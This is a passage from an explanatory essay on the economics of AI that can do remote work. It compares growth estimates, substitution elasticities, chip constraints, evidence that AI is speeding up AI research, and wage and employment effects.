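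Acemoglu's formula gives much larger gains with different inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. That is roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

None of these estimates the effect of AI crossing the remote-work threshold. The savings that Acemoglu and Arnon use come mostly from early chatbots helping people write, answer customers and program. AI that could do remote jobs would save far more, and on many more tasks. If it did all of Barnett's 34% of tasks at a tenth of the cost, and labour earned two thirds of income, the formula would give a gain of 0.34 × 0.90 × 2/3, or about 20%.

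Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. For the 15% fall in in-person work, it gives a 9.9% fall in output (0.66 × 15%), very close to the answers from Barnett's model. It is unreliable for a hundredfold rise in remote work because the weights change as remote work gets cheaper. At σ = 0.5, the weight of remote work falls from 34% to below 1%, and at σ = 10 it rises to 96%.

### Weak links

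The idea that cheap remote work would soon stop mattering is related to Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did two centuries earlier. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise leave for jobs where productivity has grown, so live music has become expensive compared with manufactured goods. The activities that improve slowest take up a growing share of spending, which slows the growth of the whole economy. If AI made remote work almost free, most spending would go to care, building and repairs.

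Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a growth model. They call tasks weak links when output can be no greater than the scarcest of them allows. A hospital with perfect records and no nurses treats nobody. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Then output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

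To represent AI that can do anything a remote worker does with a computer, the paper assumes that AI automates tasks earning half of labour's income. Labour receives two thirds of all income, so the automated share, s, is one third. At its preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ = 0.3, the paper reports that output would rise by 18%, though its formula gives 19%. Output would be 1.5 times today's at σ = 0.5 and 3.4 times today's at σ = 0.75.

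Jones and Tonetti's formula is the same as Barnett's if remote work is unlimited and nobody changes jobs. They get an 18% gain where Barnett gets a doubling because they use a lower σ and assume that displaced workers add nothing to the remaining tasks. If we keep σ at 0.3 but let half of Barnett's displaced workers find other jobs, output rises to 1.5 times today's. An 18% gain is probably too low for the long run, unless displaced office workers can't or won't do in-person work.

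Jones and Tonetti defend a low σ in two ways. First, they cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 from the large literature on how easily machines replace labour. They argue that these are upper limits for σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise. Havranek and Kolcunova, who co-wrote the review that gives the 0.3, conclude that the evidence firmly rejects a value of 1. Barnett's optimistic case relies on a review of skilled and unskilled labour that Tomas Havranek also co-wrote.

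Their other evidence is that the share of US business income going to computing equipment has fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. We would expect this if σ is below 1, and it is better evidence for AI than farming or food because computers are much more like AI. But the figures come from a 2024 release, before most of the recent spending on AI data centres. Ordinary computers also can't do a remote worker's whole job. They needed people to operate them, so it's not surprising that adding computers without adding people had limited value.

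Jones and Tonetti also consider AI becoming infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks. Output is then multiplied by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. They suggest the last 5% might include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers used in research invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that the large gains come only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

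### The physical half of the economy

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) describes the same limit in physical terms. Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, wanted to explain why their fields expect such different things. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they explained that the intelligence sector covers whatever people can do virtually, so it is nearly the same as remote work. Surgery, arguing in court and classroom teaching count as physical, although they require a lot of thought.

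Each sector has its own workers and capital, and AI capital grows far faster than machines and buildings. If the two sectors complement each other, each additional unit of intelligence adds less, and output levels off however fast AI improves. Kording and Marinescu call this saturation. For example, better teaching materials help a school up to a point, but someone still has to deliver them in a classroom. Similarly, a smarter controller speeds up a car plant only until the machines reach their mechanical limits.

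They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between the sectors, equal to an estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing, which Jones and Tonetti give as 0.5 to 0.7. With those values, Barnett's formula makes output 1.9 to 2.8 times today's. So even a model built around saturation is consistent with output doubling if half the displaced workers find other jobs.

Their evidence for saturation is less convincing than their examples. They point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that extra researchers have contributed less and less to science. But differences between individuals are weak evidence about the effect of adding billions of workers who can work around the clock. The decline in what each researcher contributes is more relevant, but research still produces discoveries. Each one now takes more people, and a vast supply of AI workers would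 provide the extra labor.

Kording and Marinescu show that if virtual products can replace physical ones, output can keep growing even when physical production stops growing. Someone who consults a doctor by video, for example, doesn't need a consulting room. They suggest that technology might gradually turn more physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise σ over time. In their framework, people who expect explosive growth are assuming that this substitution is already easy.

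### Why the estimates differ so much

The table lists the main estimates in order of size. Acemoglu's covers ten years and Arnon's runs to 2075. The others compare two states of the economy and have no time frame.

| Calculation | Work that AI takes over | Other assumptions | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of the economy | Those tasks become 14% cheaper | 0.7% (TFP) |
| Arnon | About 15% of the economy | Labour costs on those tasks fall by 40% | 3.7% |
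| Jones and Tonetti | A third of the economy | Unlimited supply, σ = 0.3, nobody changes jobs | 18% |
| Jones and Tonetti | A third of the economy | Unlimited supply, σ = 0.5, nobody changes jobs | 50% |
| Barnett | 34% of tasks | 100 times the supply, σ = 0.5, half change jobs | 89% |
| Barnett | 34% of tasks | 100 times the supply, σ = 10, half change jobs | About 3,000% |

Acemoglu and Arnon estimate small gains in output mainly because they assume that AI takes over little work and saves only part of its cost. Those assumptions were reasonable for the chatbots they had data on, but are of little use for estimating the effect of systems that could do a remote worker's whole job. For those systems, even Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of about 20%.

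The larger disagreement is about which work to count. Acemoglu asks how much the economy would save on the work it does now, and that saving can't exceed what the work costs. Barnett also counts work that nobody does today because it would need too many people. With a hundred times as many lawyers and software developers, every tenant could have a lawyer and every corner shop could have its own developer. Whether this would make people much richer depends on how much the extra work is worth to them. At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in remote work provides nearly all of the gain. A vast new supply of labour would therefore produce explosive growth only if σ were above 1, and the evidence for that is weak. An output gain of 50% to 150% fits the evidence better than a thirtyfold one.

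The strongest objections to the low values of σ concern what happens after firms have had time to adapt. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy has a fixed set of tasks and that inventions are new ways of doing them. For example, they treat a GPS-guided tractor as a new way of tilling the soil. They also tried a version with new kinds of goods, which was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions. But if AI leads people to want things that need little physical work, their spending could shift towards what AI does well.

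*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists things that Jones and Tonetti's model lacks, including digital workers whose numbers can grow quickly and inventors who concentrate on the bottlenecks. Adding digital workers wouldn't change their remote-work calculation, which already treats AI as infinitely productive at every remote task. Directing inventors at the bottlenecks could change it a lot, and firms would have a strong incentive to do so because almost all the money would be in the scarce tasks. For example, a hundred times as many engineers would add little by drawing more house plans, but they might design a house that four people could build in a week.

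## Would growth stay faster, or would output rise only once?

A gain of 50% to 150% in the size of the economy could happen once and then stop. Economists call a one-time gain a level effect and a lasting rise in the economy's growth rate a growth effect.

A one-time rise in output and lasting faster growth can look the same for years. The table compares three economies whose output doubles over ten years, which takes growth of about 7.2% a year. After that, one stops growing, another keeps growing at 7.2%, and in the third each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

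| Year | Level effect | Growth effect | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 200 | 283 | 400 |
| 17.5 | 200 | 336 | 800 |
| 20 | 200 | 400 | No finite value |

The first ten years of figures aren't enough to tell the three economies apart. No real economy could follow the last column to year 20, because it would run out of some necessary input first.

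A gain of 50% to 150% would add about 4 to 10 percentage points to annual growth if it came over ten years, and 2 to 5 points if it took twenty. Growth would then return to its old rate, though people would stay richer. For growth to stay faster, AI would have to keep adding to output after it had taken over the remote work that people do now. It could do this by multiplying the number of workers or by speeding up invention.

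### Workers that firms can build

An economy can't grow for long by adding machines alone. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a twentieth, because nobody is free to use it. If AI and robots could do all the work, the owner could buy the bakers as well as the ovens, and doubling both would double the bread. Some of the extra output could then pay for more workers. In an economy like this, with fixed technology,

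growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

Suppose an artificial worker costs $100,000 with its equipment, produces $100,000 of output a year and lasts five years. If the economy invests a quarter of its output, it grows by 0.25 × 1 − 0.20, or 5% a year. If the same worker costs $50,000, growth is 30% a year. Cheaper workers would therefore raise the growth rate permanently.

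In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which AI automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. Tom Davidson's 2023 framework ties AI progress to computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit these two works with founding the economics of AI that improves itself.

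The bakery example assumes that machines can do everything. If AI does only remote work, adding AI workers can't keep growth fast unless σ is at least 1. At lower values, which fit the evidence better, extra AI workers would soon add almost nothing to output.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They define it as growth about ten times faster than is typical in today's richest economies, or roughly 20% to 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that estimate because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

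Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that many objections say physical limits or scarce inputs would soon hold growth back, without estimating how soon or by how much. This complaint was fairer in 2023 than it is now, because Jones and Tonetti have since quantified the bottleneck. However, their estimate depends on a fixed σ. Erdil and Besiroglu's odds also cover AI that can automate much more than remote work.

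Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how such a transition might unfold. It combines models of how computing power produces better AI and how better AI automates more tasks with a growth model in which people decide how much to invest. It also includes adjustment costs, so building twice as many data centres in a year costs more than twice as much. The formula above omits these costs and lets an economy turn any amount of output into workers immediately. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, so GATE is better for learning which assumptions matter than for forecasting.

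### How many AI workers could today's chips run?

The supply of chips limits how many AI workers there could be. For a rough estimate, assume that the world's AI chips add up to the equivalent of 40 million H100s, that half of them are available to run AI workers, and that they run all week:

full-time AI workers = available chips × 168 hours ÷ chip-hours needed per hour of work ÷ 40 hours

The 40 million is a round assumption, and the answer scales with it. The larger uncertainty is how much computing an hour of work takes. Barnett's footnote has ten billion AI workers running on 250 million H100s, or 40 per chip. The budget in the Remote Labor Index implies far fewer. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, and projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, so the budget was about $5.20 per hour of human work. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that buys about 2.1 chip-hours for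 each hour of human work.

| Basis for the estimate | Chip-hours per hour of work | Full-time AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's footnote | 0.025 | 3.4 billion |
| Fable 5's project budget | 2.1 | 40 million |

Barnett's figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that chips work at maximum efficiency. The lower estimate may be too low, because the $150 was a ceiling and Anthropic's prices include its profit, or too high, because Fable 5 failed most of the projects. For comparison, roughly 60 million Americans have jobs that could be done from home by Dingel and Neiman's rule.

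Barnett's hundredfold increase in remote work would take about 5.4 billion AI workers for the United States alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the lower estimate of the number of AI workers would reach 5.4 billion in about four years, but that many workers would need 5.4 billion H100s. Those chips would draw around twice as much electricity as the world now generates. At $20,000 each, they would cost $108 trillion, close to a year of world output.

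Better software is the more plausible way to get there. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the computing power needed to run a model fell as quickly, the same 5.4 billion workers would need fewer than 70 million H100s after four years. Chips will probably limit the number of AI workers for the next few years, but that is a weak reason to doubt that there could be many in the 2030s.

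Money and politics could also slow construction. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues that AI companies may "run out of GDP" because the economy won't grow fast enough to pay for their ever larger investments. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

### Research is remote work too

Much research happens at a computer, so AI that could do remote work could also serve as additional researchers. Adding researchers might do more for growth than adding accountants, because an invention can raise the output of everyone who uses it, including plumbers and nurses.

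More researchers would not necessarily make growth permanently faster, though, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose the stock of technology is 100 and researchers add 2 units a year, so it grows by 2%. If AI makes the research effort ten times larger, they add 20 units a year. Technology grows by 20% in the first year, but by only 6.7% after ten years, because the same 20 units are then added to a stock of 300. After 45 years growth is back to 2%, although people have far better technology.

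In the example, growth stays at 20% only if research effort grows as fast as technology does. Better technology could itself cause this by making AI researchers cheaper or more capable. If research effort grew faster than technology, growth would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that, without such feedback, industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep progress steady.

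Research also includes work that AI can't do at a computer. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four at a desk and six in laboratory work and patient trials. If AI made the desk work instantaneous, the drug would still take six years. A firm that developed one drug after another would finish them 1.7 times as fast, however many AI chemists it had. It might do better if the AI chemists chose more promising drugs, so that fewer trials failed.

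A feedback loop should appear first in AI research, which depends much less on laboratories. AI experiments run on chips, though, and the supply of chips could limit the loop. In 2024 final training runs took only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development, and the rest went to experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

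METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a review of Anthropic's research on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At the earlier rate, a year of this progress would have taken about two years.

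METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025 (about 1.9 times), but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase. It attributes about 80% of the increase to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6.

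The estimate could be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It is also hard to verify, because Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

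Anthropic's own estimate is almost the same. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the document it published with Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards) gives a speed-up of 1.88 times, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28. This doesn't independently confirm METR's figure, because both come from Anthropic's index.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company at first judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. A day after the release, it said in the filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. Mowshowitz argues that it had already met the threshold, since 32 of Anthropic's 100 re-runs of its estimate gave a result of 2 or more. He is right that a range of 1.62 to 2.28 can't rule out a doubling. Anthropic also has incentives in both directions, because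 fast progress appeals to investors but crossing a safety threshold brings obligations.

The scores also bear on whether the speed-up is a one-off. Anthropic earlier described its recent gains as a single jump in ability, but now says the scores fit a change of slope better, meaning that its models have kept improving at a faster rate. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could still argue for a single jump from the released models alone, but the unreleased ones make that much harder. The record of faster progress is still only a year long.

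### What the researchers themselves report

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. If both the 12 and the 1.9 were right, most of the time saved would be going into work that doesn't speed up the company as a whole, because of other limits such as the supply of chips for experiments.

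Outside Anthropic, technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported in May that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times. Anthropic's developers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, and METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

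A controlled trial would be better evidence, but it has become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part in its latest experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gain less from AI, so the trial would understate the effect.

These figures don't show which parts of research AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, from monitoring training runs to keeping large groups of chips working, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it alone). The ratings are the researchers' own impressions, but the list helps explain why a high test score may mean little for research as a whole. A model that can adjust a small language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects without a clear measure of success.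 Anthropic told METR that AI still mostly assists its researchers, though there are signs that it will soon contribute more by itself.

### Why the feedback doesn't yet sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a chain reaction. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster even with no additional staff or chips. They estimate whether this is happening by multiplying three numbers:

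return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better methods on AI > 1

The first number, the return to research, is the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given ability) divided by the growth of research effort. It is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5, because a 1% increase in efficiency raises the capabilities index by about 0.065 points. The middle number is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic at least 15% more productive.

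The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers much. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% a point, below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

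With 9%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. Each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, which leads to a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or about 2.5 times the original improvement. If AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the product would be about 0.3 and the total about 1.4 times the original. Feedback too weak to sustain itself could therefore account for a doubling in the pace of progress like Anthropic's. Similarly, in an epidemic, one case leads to several others even if each patient infects fewer than one person on average. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same idea to define a reproduction number for AI, and concludes that progress can be fast when the number is below 1 and that the number can exceed 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

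Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues published their calculation in September, before METR's report on Anthropic. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the review, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. The evidence on chips for experiments is especially limited because companies don't publish how they divide their spending.

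Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that step's computing needs to zero, training would become twice as efficient and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new designs.

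### From better AI to a faster-growing economy

The effect on the economy depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve the methods for building AI, from broad ones, which are useful for most other work. Progress could accelerate in narrow abilities alone, because computers can check code and mathematics automatically. An accountant's judgment of whether a customer will pay is much harder to check. METR's 1.9 comes from tasks that computers can check, so it is weak evidence that AI is improving twice as fast at remote work as a whole. But a system that is excellent at finding better algorithms might also discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, and the narrow progress would then spread to other work.

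Sales create another feedback loop, because a better model earns more money, which the company can spend on chips that help it build the next one. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending. If other firms needed only a few times as much remote work as they buy today, revenue would eventually level off, and so would spending on chips. Slow progress in physical work could then hold back AI research as well as the rest of the economy.

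## What would happen to wages and jobs?

If AI could do remote work for a few dollars an hour, employers would not pay a person much more than that to do the same work. Pay for other work, such as nursing and plumbing, could rise because the office work that supports it would cost much less. Whether workers as a whole were better off would depend on how many accountants and programmers could find other jobs, and on how scarce AI remained.

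### Displacement and productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate two effects of automation on the demand for workers, either of which can be larger. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people were paid to do. The productivity effect is the rise in demand that follows because the work now costs less. Firms produce more and customers have money left over, so employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.

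Take a town of 100 workers who all earn $50 an hour. As in Barnett's model, 34 of them do remote work and 66 work in person. An AI system that does remote work equally well then becomes available for $5 an hour, about what the testers let Fable 5 spend per hour of human work on the Remote Labor Index. If firms compete away any excess profit, Barnett's formula at σ = 0.5 implies that pay has to satisfy

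0.34 × √(remote pay ÷ 50) + 0.66 × √(in-person pay ÷ 50) = 1

Because of the displacement effect, a remote worker can't charge more than $5. The first term falls from 0.34 to 0.11, so in-person pay has to rise to about $91 to bring the total back to 1. This rise is the productivity effect. The town's total pay depends on how many remote workers change jobs.

| Remote workers who move to in-person work | Total pay per hour | Change |
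|---|---|---|
| None | $6,200 | +24% |
| Half | $7,670 | +53% |
| All | $9,140 | +83% |

Total pay rises even if nobody moves, but in that case a third of the town loses 90% of its income. The example may also overstate pay for the people who do move, because the formula leaves out vans, clinics and tools. If the town had no more of those than before, 34 extra people would be sharing them, and pay for in-person work would rise by less or fall.

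Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", which replace people but save little money. They suggest automated customer service as an example. Suppose a support agent costs $20 an hour. A chatbot that costs $19 an hour replaces just as much of the agent's work as one that costs $2, but it saves the firm $1 an hour instead of $18, so there is little extra spending to create jobs elsewhere. AI could be a so-so technology when it crosses the remote-work threshold, because the threshold only requires a competitive cost. It could do more for other workers' pay once it got cheaper.

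### Can investment keep up with automation?

The town could buy as much AI as it wanted at $5. In reality, someone has to build the chips, and the workshops for the people who change jobs. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this as a race between automation and investment. Tasks differ in how much computing they require, and each year machines can do tasks that require more. Automation raises wages at first, because machines are plentiful and people are needed for everything else. But as machines spread over more tasks, people crowd into the few that remain. Eventually some people go back to doing work that a machine could do, and earn what it would cost to have a machine do it.

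Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling as more tasks are automated. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and tasks are hard to substitute for one another (σ = 0.2). Wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by about 85%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The two AGI scenarios use Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

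| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise about 2% a year, as output does |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

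"Collapse" has a specific size here. With the paper's starting values, wages end up at about 36% of their initial level.

The last scenario is closest to AI crossing the remote-work threshold. Korinek and Suh say it might happen through, for example, rapid automation of cognitive jobs. Wages recover because investment catches up while people still have tasks that machines can't do. A real recovery would probably take longer than the simulated one, which assumes that everyone can do every remaining task, so that an office worker can become an electrician overnight.

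With the paper's parameter values, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over more than 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages stop growing. Both figures assume that a fully automated economy could grow by 18% a year. If it could grow by only 6%, they would be 3% and 6%.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automated research improves the outlook, because better technology raises everyone's pay, including that of people whose wages have already collapsed.

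### Higher wages, but a vanishing share of income

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy where AI can do all work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power. He concludes that wages would be tied to the cost of the computing power that could replace each worker. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

Suppose a chip takes two hours to do an hour of a translator's work, and could earn $2.50 an hour doing something else. Using the chip would cost a firm $5 for each hour of the translator's work, so the translator can earn up to $5 an hour. Restrepo expects firms to automate everything that growth depends on, such as energy and science. They might leave other work, such as hospitality or live performance, to people, but only because people do it for less than the computing power would cost.

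Total wages therefore have a ceiling, while computing power and output keep growing. Suppose wages are 60 out of a total income of 100. If wages rise to 90 while total income grows to 9,000, workers earn 50% more, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 1%.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. The argument assumes competitive markets, in which the economy already uses people where they add most to output. Moving 1% of workers to a zone without AI, where they would work as people do today, therefore couldn't raise total output. So those workers must already earn at least what they would produce in the zone.

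This holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the people in the zone need land or electricity, they have to outbid the data centres for it. Restrepo accepts this, but thinks AI would also help expand the supply of both.

The condition also explains why wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but not in Restrepo's. Korinek and Suh's workers use machines and buildings. Once machines can do everything, the return on capital roughly triples, so a worker who needs a van and a workshop pays about three times as much to rent them. Real workers use a lot of equipment, so Restrepo's lower limit on wages is probably too high unless AI also raises productivity in other ways.

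His result is also about total wages, so individuals could still lose a lot. If computing power limits automation, he expects people to move out of automated tasks gradually. If AI's abilities are the limit, a breakthrough could automate a task suddenly, and workers' pay would drop sharply once AI could do all their tasks. Workers whose tasks AI still couldn't do would earn large wage premiums for a while.

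Falling wages would not necessarily make people poor, because wages aren't their only income. Barnett raised the possibility of such a fall in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025). In *Life after work* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded a start-up that aims to automate work, argued that most people would still end up much better off, partly through income from investments. Their argument is harder to apply to people who own little and would depend on taxes and transfers.

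### What could keep people in work

The economist Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do least badly, even if someone else does everything better. In his example, a given amount of computing power produces $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but every hour it spends on medicine gives up $2,000 of engineering, so the human keeps the job.

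The example depends on computing power being scarce. Suppose firms could build more of it for $100 an hour. They would keep building until its least valuable use was worth about $100 an hour. An AI doctor would then provide what had been $1,000 of medicine for $100, so the human doctor's $200 of medicine would sell for $20. The human doctor would still have a comparative advantage but would earn a tenth as much. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the general point that wages and the number of jobs can't be inferred from comparative advantage.

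Smith argues that a richer society would always find more valuable uses for AI, so AI's time would stay expensive. He accepts that this comparative advantage argument fails if people and AI compete for the same resource. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care that were worth more in other uses. Smith therefore favours some limit on how much land and energy data centres can use.

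AI labour may not stay scarce for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions based on efficient open models. If the frontier agents worked around the clock at a person's pace, they would do the work of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time people. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

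The creation of new tasks for workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, is the second reason for optimism and the one with the most historical evidence. As American farms mechanised quickly, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. But total demand for workers rose, because industry grew and created new kinds of factory and clerical jobs. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced US labour demand by about 0.48% a year and new tasks added 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks added only 0.35%.

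New tasks help people only if AI can't do them, or if there isn't enough AI to do them all. Korinek and Suh say that a new job usually recombines old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new task, but it consists of deciding what you want, typing, reading and judging the result. An AI system that could do any remote job could probably learn new remote jobs too, perhaps faster than people, though new in-person tasks would be safer. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, bets in *Import AI 464* that AI's useful abilities are growing faster than people can find new advantages over it.

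The third reason is that some customers want a person to do the work. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects work to move into a "relational sector", where the person who provides something is part of its value. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything, provided society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge or priest. They call these "nostalgic jobs". Unlike the other two arguments, this one doesn't depend on AI labour being scarce. It gets stronger as AI makes other goods plentiful, because people who already have enough cars and clothes will spend more on concerts.

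Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work could in theory push labour's share of income towards 100%, but argues that this probably won't happen. Land, patents and natural beaches would also stay scarce, and people could spend their money on those instead. People also have limited time, and watching a human performer would leave less of it for other entertainment that may be far better. Today the whole US arts, entertainment and recreation industry is 1.1% of GDP. Wages could still rise in absolute terms even if labour's share fell.

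People's preference for human contact would help nurses and musicians more than today's remote workers. Some clients would insist on a human therapist or tutor on a video call, but few policyholders care whether a human processes their insurance claim.

### When remote work moved to cheaper people

Employers have had access to much cheaper remote workers before. In 2007 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were offshorable or would be within a decade or two, meaning that firms could move the work abroad. He ranked occupations based on whether workers could deliver the results electronically without much loss of quality, which is close to the definition of remote work used here. Computer programmers and data entry clerks were at the top. He found little connection between how offshorable a job was and how much education it required.

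Blinder didn't estimate how many jobs would leave, and mass job losses didn't follow. The United States had about 13 million more jobs in 2019 than in 2007, and unemployment was below 4%. Adam Ozimek, then an economist at Upwork, re-examined Blinder's list in *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) and concluded that most of the feared losses had not appeared. Workers in the offshorable occupations had instead become more likely to work from home in America. Some occupations did shrink. The number of computer programmers roughly halved over those years, while the number of software developers, whose work is just as easy to send abroad, grew by several hundred thousand.

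Offshoring is a reason not to treat what firms could do as a forecast of what they will do. It is weaker evidence that AI will be harmless to workers, because foreign workers were scarce and AI may not be. When American firms hired more programmers in Bangalore, programmers' pay there rose and the savings shrank. Firms also had to recruit and manage people many time zones away. When demand for AI rises, companies build more chips, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling.

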